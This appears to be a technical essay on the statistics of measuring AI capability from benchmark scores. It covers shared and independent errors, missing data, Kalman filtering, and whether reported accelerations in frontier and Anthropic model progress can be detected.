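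Other errors affect one group of benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Near a score of 50%, 11 percentage points correspond to about 2 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but 5.5 on one as shallow as WeirdML. Engineers at Anthropic traced a discrepancy in agentic scores to their test environment, which shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its resource limit. Faults like these lower scores on agentic tasks but not on written questions, so in a factor analysis they could look like a lack of agentic ability.

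Contamination and tuning to benchmarks push scores up. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched benchmarks for questions with wrong answer keys, including some benchmarks for reward models, which judge other models' answers. One reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for its peers. Training on the test would explain that gap, but greater ability would not. If a developer tunes its models to all the popular benchmarks, the scores all rise together.

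Some settings have little effect on scores. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of answers for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with 198 questions.

An error shared by the benchmarks and drawn independently at each release adds s² to the variance of the readings but nothing to the covariance between releases. In a time series, it therefore looks like a real change in capability that vanishes by the next release. The analyst can estimate r₁ from disagreement between benchmarks, but has to separate s² from process noise using the same few releases as before, so the likelihood again has a ridge.

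### Lasting differences between models

Some real differences also vanish at the next release. Suppose a developer makes one flagship smaller to keep its price down, then returns to the usual size. The smaller model will be less capable for as long as it exists, but the developer hasn't become worse at building models. A reading of model m at time t then has four parts:

$$\bar y_m = c_t + d_m + u_m + \bar v_m$$

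Here c is the level of the developer's models, d is the lasting difference between this model and that level, u is the shared release error, and v̄ is the average of the independent errors.

| Part | Moves all of the model's scores? | Still there after retesting with a new setup and new benchmarks? | Carries over to the next release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's level, c | Yes | Yes | Yes, in part or in full |
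| Lasting difference, d | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared release error, u | Yes | No | No |
| Independent errors, v̄ | No | No | No |

These differences in behaviour allow each variance to be calculated. Suppose the readings have a variance of 32 after the trend is removed, and independent errors contribute 7 of this, estimated from the disagreement between benchmarks. Two evaluators test the same models with unrelated setups and different benchmarks, and their readings have a covariance of 16, which is the combined variance of c and d. The shared error therefore has a variance of 32 − 7 − 16 = 9. Readings one and two quarters apart have covariances of 7.8 and 6.1, so the formula from the single-series case gives c a variance of 7.8²/6.1, or about 10, which leaves about 6 for d.

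Without the second evaluator, the analyst would know only that d and u have a combined variance of 15. The analyst could still estimate the developer's pace, because both are noise for that purpose, but would not know enough to choose a model, since a customer benefits from d but not from u.

### Evidence from 4,000 models

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined what benchmarks have in common using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. All the models have scores on the same six benchmarks, which include tests of mathematics, graduate-level science and instruction following.

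Hardy and colleagues compared six factor structures on repeated random samples of questions. They preferred one with a general factor behind every question and a smaller factor for each benchmark. All six structures underestimated the correlations between questions on different benchmarks, and some pairs of questions had correlations that the factors did not explain. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the preferred structure's score on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. The unexplained correlations could come from shared errors or from abilities that the structures omit. In either case, the errors are not independent, and the three-benchmark calculation requires independent errors.

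They also ran a generalizability study, which divides the variance in scores among different conditions. The conditions were the benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who submitted the model, and its deployment type, such as chat-tuned.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark difficulty | 43.1% | None if every model takes every test |
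| Contributor | 8.6% | Same on every benchmark |
| Architecture | 4.2% | Same on every benchmark |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | Same on every benchmark |
| Combinations of the last three | 12.5% | Same on every benchmark |
| Combinations that involve the benchmark | 14.8% | Changes from benchmark to benchmark |
| Remainder | 15.0% | Mostly unpredictable |

Differences between models that hold on every benchmark thus make up 27.2% of the variance, and those that do not make up 29.8%, counting the remainder. If the remainder is independent from one benchmark to the next, the reliability of a ranking based on K benchmarks is

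$$G = \frac{0.272}{0.272 + 0.298/K}$$

Reliability rises from 0.48 with one benchmark to 0.85 with six and 0.95 with twenty, but the formula treats everything that is stable across benchmarks as true, including errors shared by all of a release's scores. The study did not vary the evaluator, the test setup or the date, so a model that was run badly on all six tests would count as reliably weak.

The contributor share doesn't measure that error either. Hardy and colleagues link it to differences in training data, computing power and tuning, which can improve a model's actual ability. The contributor share was larger than the architecture share at every level of grouping the researchers tried, but the 95% intervals overlap widely (3–13% for contributors and 2–10% for architecture).

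The study's best-known reliability figures, 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor, concern the relationship between scores and model size. If the average slope is β and slopes vary between contexts with variance τ², the reliability is β²/(β² + τ²). A reliability of 0.53 means that τ² is almost as large as β². Hardy and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly interchangeable. Differences between benchmarks cause 30% of the instability in raw scores, while the general factor excludes those differences. Neither figure shows how accurately benchmarks measure a single model or measure change over time.

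Ranking models by the general factor changed the order most at the very top of the list, where the frontier models are. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. The new order isn't necessarily more accurate, because the calculation also used each model's size, tuning and contributor. Many entries are variants of the same few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent models would.

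### How precise one score is

The figure of 7 points of noise per benchmark is an average over models of all abilities. A benchmark is far more precise for models near its own difficulty. Håvard Tveit Ihle and Mathias Bynke, in *a benchmark is a sensor*, calculate the precision by dividing the noise in a score by the steepness of the S-curve at that score:

$$\text{error in ECI} = \frac{\text{noise in the score}}{\alpha\,p\,(1-p)}$$

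where p is the score. They estimate the noise from how far actual scores fall from the curve, and treat it as the same at every score. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, a score of 50% would imply an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. These figures correspond to a slope of about 0.20 and noise of about 4 percentage points.

Ihle and Bynke note that noise near 0% and 100% is usually smaller than their constant figure. Epoch AI allows for this in the ECI. The table shows how the ECI's noise formula would change the error bars if the noise at 50% stayed the same.

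| Score | Implied ECI | Error with constant noise | Error with shrinking noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 161.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 168.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 172.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 176.0 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 184.1 | 19 | 3.8 |

Adding benchmarks that a model has almost solved is an inefficient way to measure its capability. It would take about 28 independent benchmarks with scores of 95% to match one with a score of 50% if the noise is constant, or about five if the noise shrinks.

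Even ±0.75 is probably too narrow. Chance alone produces more than 4 percentage points of noise at a score of 50% on any test with fewer than about 170 questions. The error bars also leave out shared release errors and uncertainty about the curve.

### Curved scores in a filter

The standard Kalman filter assumes that scores rise linearly with capability and are equally noisy at every capability level. An extended Kalman filter replaces the S-curve relating capability to score with its tangent at the forecast capability. If the forecast score is p, the tangent's slope is αp(1 − p), and the ECI's formula gives a noise variance of 4σ_b²p(1 − p). The filter then updates its capability estimate as usual.

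For example, suppose the forecast is 160 with a standard deviation of 3, and the model is tested on FrontierMath Tier 4. The expected score is 42%. A score of 50% raises the estimate to 161.5 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.7. A score of 95% raises the estimate to 170 with the same standard deviation, even though the curve is almost flat there, so the score gives only a rough idea of capability. The filter can recompute the tangent at the new estimate and repeat the update until the estimate stops changing, or it can avoid tangents by representing the possible capabilities with many random draws.

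Converting scores to log-odds straightens the curve but makes the noise more uneven. Under the ECI's formula, the log-odds noise is 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, so a single r for each benchmark no longer works. The analyst should calculate the noise from the forecast score, not the actual one. Otherwise, near the top, a score that is high by chance gets less weight than one that is low by chance, and the estimate is too low on average.

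Evaluators can also avoid the flat parts of the curve by choosing suitable questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the difficulty and slope of each question from the answers of 102 models. For each new model, they then repeatedly picked the question with the most information about its ability:

$$I = a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where a is the question's slope and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The information is greatest when the question's difficulty equals the model's current estimated ability.

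The question-selection method was tested on saved copies of six language models during training. It cut an index of step-to-step variation from 30.5 to 6.1 compared with an existing method that uses 100 questions per benchmark. On MMLU, its scores varied less than those from random selection and better predicted results on a related benchmark, with a fiftieth of the questions. But the index counts every rise and fall in the scores, so real temporary losses of ability also raise it. Choosing better questions can't correct a fault in the test setup, and it depends on earlier models having answered the hard questions often enough to show how difficult they are.

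### Why scores are missing

The average model has only a few scores, so the choice of benchmarks matters. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks highlighted in the announcements, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. About four in five scores in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table come from developers' own materials.

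Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. A score is missing completely at random if the cause has nothing to do with any score, as when a server is overloaded. It is missing at random if the cause depends only on information the analyst has, such as the release date. It is missing not at random if the cause depends on the missing score itself, as when a developer withholds a poor result. Individual answers go missing for similar reasons, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) mentions slow connections, rate limits and questions that trigger a model's safety rules.

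Selective reporting can turn independent noise into a shared error. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, each with 7 points of independent noise, and publishes the five on which its model did best relative to its true capability. On average, those scores overstate capability by about 5 ECI points, or more than four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. They also agree more closely than five randomly chosen scores would, so the analyst underestimates the noise. If the developer always selects scores this way, the bias doesn't affect its trend, but a change in reporting habits would look like a change in progress.

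No one seems to have directly measured how often this happens. It can happen without developers misreporting anything. Epoch AI says that developers' published GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs, despite older exceptions such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's own results have a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points, so this check would usually miss an exaggeration of less than about 5 points in a single model's score.

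How well a Kalman filter handles missing scores depends on why they are missing. Slipetz, Falk and Henry (2023), in *Missing Data in Discrete Time State-Space Modeling of Ecological Momentary Assessment Data*, simulated repeated psychological surveys with different patterns of missing answers. The filter's estimates were good when the gaps were random or depended on other observed variables or the date. They were more biased and variable when the gaps depended on the missing value itself or on earlier values of the same variable. AI benchmark data can have both of these harder patterns, because developers may leave out poor results and evaluators may stop using a benchmark once earlier models have nearly solved it.

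Evaluators rarely run old models on new tests, mainly because they prefer to spend their money on recent models. The missing scores do less harm if the analyst knows the release dates and some models have scores on both old and new tests. But if evaluators run an old model on a new test only when they expect an interesting result, the release dates no longer explain which scores are missing.

Dropping every model with a missing score is a poor solution because it can leave few models and bias the filter. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, the largest complete block with 13 benchmarks contains only six models. *State space model multiple imputation for missing data* (2022) proves that deleting incomplete rows biases a Kalman filter's estimate if the hidden quantity changes over time, but not if it is constant. Deleting a row removes its date, so the filter treats the releases before and after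 the gap as consecutive. In the flagship example, the forecast after a skipped quarter should be 163.5 with a variance of 14. Without the date, the filter would forecast 160 with a variance of 9. The remedy is to keep the date and leave out only the missing scores.

Even for a constant quantity, dropping rows with missing results is safe only if whether a result is missing is unrelated to its value. Before dropping 181 of 4,576 leaderboard models, Kearns looked for a relationship between missing results and model size, date or overall performance, and found none. This check can't rule out a relationship between whether a score is missing and what it would have been.

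### Designs that separate the sources of noise

Rerunning frozen models under several independent setups would measure the shared release error directly. Testing 25 models under three setups each, with enough benchmarks to average out the independent errors, would estimate s² to within about 20%. Beyond roughly that precision, knowing the measurement noise better helps little. The reruns would take weeks instead of years. The setups would have to differ in provider, scaffold and settings, because repeating a faulty setup repeats its error. Evaluators would also need continued access to the models. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) compiled over a million answers from 18 frontier models, but 4.3% of its table is empty, partly because some models were no longer available.

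Fixed anchor tests would help with missing scores and with comparisons over time. Every released model would take the same secret tests, and an independent evaluator would publish all the results. The questions would need to range from easy to extremely hard so that the tests stayed informative for years. When evaluators replaced some questions, enough models would have to take both the old and new versions to link the two sets of scores.

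Item-level data, meaning each model's answer to each question, would show where errors in a benchmark score come from. Ho and colleagues consider it a promising next step for their method. An analyst could separate the luck of individual answers from other noise, look for questions whose errors are correlated, and choose questions whose difficulty is close to a model's ability. Errors in the tests would also be easier to find. Of the 200 questions that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged as most suspicious, 95% had wrong answer keys. In the Stanford AIMS Lab collection of 84 benchmarks, 69 already have item-level results, though developers could train on any questions published with them.

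None of these designs would reduce the lasting differences between a developer's models. In the example where those differences had a variance of 6, each release would typically be about 2.4 points above or below the developer's level even with perfect tests, and only more releases would average out these differences.

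## Whether a change in the pace of progress can be detected

One of Anthropic's safety thresholds depends on how fast its models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches this threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Forecasters also react to estimates of the pace of progress. After METR published one in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI systems good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

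Researchers have reported two separate accelerations, one in the industry's frontier in 2024 and one in Anthropic's models from late 2025.

### The industry in 2024

Ho and colleagues look for an acceleration by fitting a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities of record-setting models. They estimate the date of the bend as part of the fit, then divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, they count an acceleration as detected.

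The first trial used simulated data in which capability growth suddenly sped up while benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate. With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if every model sped up. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, whereas a fourfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a twofold one.

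The test also gave false alarms in simulations where the pace was constant, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. That would raise a prior probability of 20% to about 40%.

On real data, the slope of the line rises in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. The ratio is 1.95, just below the test's threshold of 2, so the test did not detect an acceleration. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest that time-series methods might do better.

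A later analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% in October 2024. The ECI result mostly repeats Ho and colleagues' finding, because the ECI uses their method and much of the same data. The time-horizon result comes from different tasks, but its scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard tasks are for AI as a function of how long they take people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons would therefore seem to grow faster while frontier models cross the range from 2 to 30 minutes, even if the models were improving at a constant pace.

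Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests each description of the trend more strictly, by how well it predicts models that weren't used to fit it. The analysts fitted eight curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. The simplest curve was one straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models.

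For the ECI, the analysts fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added one model at a time to the fitted data, refitting and measuring again until the data ran out. They ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the six months following the fitted data. To test the ranking, they checked whether removing any single model, or any block of a tenth of the days, changed which curve came first. They also repeated the whole analysis with the data prepared in four ways, such as using only record-setters or using all the main numbered releases of three developers.

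On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that bend upwards. The two separate lines did best overall. They show a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual metrics, so the new pace is uncertain. On WeirdML, one straight line did best. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't trained for much. However, it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

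This is good evidence, because a curve that merely fits past noise usually predicts badly. But it is evidence of only one event, since nearly all the predictions cover the same models, released after reasoning models arrived. The three metrics on which progress sped up also overlap, because they all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can easily train models by checking answers automatically. The 2024 acceleration is therefore fairly well supported for those subjects but uncertain for others.

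### Anthropic since late 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which uses Epoch AI's method and adds internal results. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

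To measure acceleration, Anthropic takes each of its models at its best setting and keeps only those that beat every earlier one. It then picks a model as the breakpoint, fits one line before it and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The later line has very few points, so moving the breakpoint by one model can change its slope a lot. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has a wide error bar.

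Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up but that AI had not doubled the pace. Staff said that people had made the main advances without much help from AI. In a survey, technical staff put their own productivity gain from Mythos Preview at around fourfold on average. Anthropic estimated that a gain of this size would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power. The staff's account of the main advances is stronger evidence than the survey, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic kept the advances secret.

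METR studied the question again with more models and more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

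The range across methods is wider than the 95% interval, particularly at the low end, where a ratio of 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration. The interval therefore understates how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4 (also reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that earlier figures may have understated Anthropic's capability, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The baseline may also matter. By October 2025, other developers had been selling reasoning models for a year, so the industry's earlier period already included much of the 2024 acceleration.

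METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Cotra notes that the reasons for attributing most of it to AI were also redacted. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend to some extent, but they have to trust METR on its cause.

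### What a fitted line leaves out

All these analyses first estimate capability, then fit lines or curves to the estimates. Independent errors in the estimates do little harm if there are enough models, because they appear as scatter around the line, which a regression accounts for. However, the regression can't account for errors shared by the estimates for recent models.

For example, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Suppose this error grows by 3 ECI points over a year, and new models' estimates depend mainly on those benchmarks. Each new model is then overrated slightly more than the last. The estimates still lie close to a straight line, but it rises by 17 points a year instead of 14.

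Precision also varies between models. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1, from December 2024, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. In its April analysis, Epoch AI gave every model the same weight when fitting the curves. The least certain estimates therefore counted as much as the most certain, and they come at the end of the series, where they most affect the latest slope.

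Analysts can avoid much of this by fitting the line separately to each of the thousands of draws that the Bayesian version of the ECI produces. Errors in the estimated difficulties and anchors differ from draw to draw, so they would widen the range of slopes. Anthropic similarly recalculated all the scores 100 times with random subsets of its benchmarks, but it used the results for the error bars on the scores and gave no interval for the slope ratio.

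Accounting for uncertainty in human task times may not change the result much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, propagated this uncertainty to the final trend in METR's time horizons. The intervals for individual models widened by 14%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor changes the level of the trend line but not its slope. An error that grows with task difficulty is more serious because it would also make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

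In a regression, a temporary run of real but random gains or losses in capability can also look like a change of pace. Suppose capability follows a random walk with drift and process noise of 20 squared points per year, as in the example of the quarterly flagships. The pace measured over one year then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points a year. If we compare one year with the 19 months before it, as METR did, the difference in pace has a standard deviation of 5.7 points a year, even with perfect measurements and a constant underlying pace. The table shows how surprising different ratios of the new pace to the old would be if the old pace was 14 points a year.

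| Ratio of new pace to old | If process noise is 20 per year | If process noise is 5 per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 standard deviations | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 2.8 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

A ratio of 1.9 would be almost conclusive evidence of a change in pace if the process noise were the smaller value. With the larger value, a ratio at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 70 comparisons, and more often if the analyst chose the dates after seeing the data.

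### What selecting records does

Most of these analyses use only models that set a record at release. Since each record is the best of several noisy scores, it tends to be too high. If three equally capable models each have an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of their scores is on average 1.7 points too high, and with ten models it is 3.1 points too high. A constant bias doesn't affect the slope, but if the number of contenders grew from three to ten within a year, the increase in bias would add 1.4 points to that year's apparent progress.

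Frequent releases can have a similar effect when an analyst holds each record constant until the next one, because new records appear soon after developers achieve them instead of months later. Epoch AI's April analysis therefore included a version that draws straight lines between successive records, and its main conclusions held.

The trend also depends on which company holds the record. In comments on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the frontier down by developer. OpenAI's pace of progress increased by a factor of about two in 2024, and since OpenAI then held most of the records, the industry's frontier seemed to speed up as well. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and the frontier followed whichever was ahead. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit as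 OpenAI from large-scale training of reasoning models, but a year later, which differs from METR's explanation.

Epoch AI's public scores weakly support a later acceleration at Anthropic. A line through the company's record scores from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 rises by 13 points a year. A second line, from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 19 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. Without Fable 5, the second line rises by 16 points a year and the ratio is 1.2, so that one model accounts for almost half of the apparent acceleration.

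More recent scores point to a faster pace. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. A year earlier the record was 153, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the frontier rose about 21 points in that year, compared with the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

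### A pace that can change

The moving-slope version of the Kalman filter estimates both capability and the pace of progress. When an observation differs from the filter's prediction, it divides the difference between noise, a one-off gain and a change of pace. Its error bar for the current pace accounts for random gains and losses in capability, which a fitted line ignores.

The filter attributes only a small part of an unexpected score to a change in pace. In the main example, process noise had a variance of 5 per quarter, measurement noise had a variance of 16, and the yearly rate of progress drifted with a variance of 4 per year. After a long series of scores, one that is 6 points above the prediction raises the estimated pace by only about 1 point a year. It takes several such scores in a row for the filter to estimate a large acceleration.

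An analyst who doesn't know how much the pace tends to wander can use a simpler test. The filter runs with the old pace held fixed, and the analyst divides each innovation by its predicted standard deviation. If the equations are right and nothing has changed, the results are independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. For n releases since the suspected change, the test statistic is

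$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{e_t}{\sqrt{L_t}}$$

If the pace is constant, Z has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.64. If the pace has risen, the innovations are positive on average, so Z tends to grow with each release.

Suppose the pace doubles from 3.5 points a quarter to 7. The first innovation after the change averages 3.5 points. The filter corrects only part of the gap before the next release, so the second averages 5.5 points and the third 6.7. The table shows how often Z would detect the change.

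| Standard deviation of measurement noise | After 1 quarter | After 2 quarters | After 4 quarters | After 6 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 16% | 33% | 71% | 91% |
| 1.5 points | 32% | 59% | 89% | 98% |
| No noise | 47% | 72% | 93% | 99% |

Detecting a doubling of the pace from a single developer's flagship models could therefore take roughly a year. Perfect benchmarks would shorten this time by a few months, but not to a few weeks, because the first quarter of faster progress looks the same as a lucky quarter. Ho and colleagues' test detects a change sooner because it uses releases from the whole industry and allows many more false alarms.

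These figures apply when the analyst knows the old pace, both variances and the date of the suspected change. Errors shared by all of a model's scores can make the measurement noise larger than the analyst believes. If it is 4 points and the analyst believes it is 1.5, the false-alarm rate is 19% after one release and 11% after four, instead of 5%. An analyst who checks after every release, or tries many starting dates, also needs a higher threshold than 1.64.

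Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which gives 12 changes in score from one model to the next. After subtracting a trend of 14 points a year, the changes have a variance of 2.3, and consecutive changes have a covariance of −1.4. If the scores follow a random walk observed with noise, these figures imply a measurement noise variance of 1.4 and a process noise variance of −0.5. A variance cannot be negative, so the best estimate of the process noise is zero. That would mean that frontier capability followed its trend exactly and all the scatter was measurement noise.

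Estimates of zero are common in short series, so this one is weak evidence that the process noise is zero. Using only records may also have affected the result, and this rough calculation does not account for the unequal gaps between releases.

The amount of process noise affects how to interpret the record of 174 in November 2026. The earlier trend predicted about 168. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 2 points, as Claude Fable 5's does. If the process noise is zero, the new record is about three standard deviations above the prediction, which is good evidence that the pace has changed. If the process noise is 20 per year, the record is only about one and a half standard deviations above, and chance gains over a few months could explain it. The scores so far aren't enough to tell which value is right.

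To be useful for detecting a change in pace, a filter would therefore need outside information about both kinds of noise. Analysts would also have to include models that set no record, give each developer its own level and pace, and note each model's size or product line. Even then, the result would hold only on the chosen scale and only if the benchmarks' difficulty stayed fixed.

### One model above the trend

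The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration began with one model, Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the company made about half a year's normal progress in the two months before that model, and asks whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above the earlier trend and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above it. The drop could come from mean reversion, noise, or a difference between the two kinds of model.

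Mean reversion is the least likely explanation. To shrink from 5.8 points to 1.0 in nine days, the lead would have to halve every three and a half days. Even if the decline is measured from 24 February, when Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, the lead would have to halve every three weeks. With the reversion speed of 1 per year used in earlier examples, 98% of the lead would have remained after nine days. In so short a time, Anthropic can't have lost most of what it had learned. Also, if the company was developing the two models side by side, their scores are not successive readings of one changing quantity.

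Noise is harder to rule out. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally capable models would differ by at least 4.8 points (2.3 standard deviations of the difference) about 2.5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 4 points, they would differ by that much about 40% of the time. The error bar for Mythos Preview was large, and analysts noticed the model because its score was unusually high, so error is more likely to have raised its score than that of a model chosen at random.

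A lasting difference between product lines would explain the pattern without relying on chance. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of redrawn versions of METR's chart, presents Mythos as replacing Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models. A larger model can be more capable than a smaller one built by the same company with the same methods in the same month. Opus 4.7 would then be near the old trend because it continues the old product line. Public scores show a similar gap between two other models, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 4.8 ECI points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. Noise could also account for some of that gap, but two gaps in the same direction are more likely if the product lines differ.

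A fitted line can make a one-off jump look like a faster pace. Suppose progress continues at 14 points a year, but halfway through the year a larger product line adds 6 points to every later record. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced records from that year rises by 23 points a year. That looks like a 64% acceleration, although the pace was 14 points a year both before and after the jump.

To tell a jump from a faster pace, analysts need models from after the jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in pace could fit the data if only Anthropic's public models are counted. Mowshowitz thinks this explanation fails once the unreleased models that METR saw are added, which also raises the estimated ratio of the new pace to the old from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay similarly finds that a jump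 at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits METR's chart quite well. Starting the faster pace ten weeks later raises that figure only to 1.69.

Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay infers that they are other versions of the same underlying models. If so, they probably share many of the same errors and shouldn't count as independent points. dprkay also thinks the whole pattern could be noise.

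The gap between the product lines may not be constant either. When dprkay leaves out the Mythos models, the remaining line rises by 34.8 AECI points per year after the acceleration, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. The smaller models might be catching up because Anthropic can use the larger ones to train them. If so, their trend would overstate how fast Anthropic's best models are improving.
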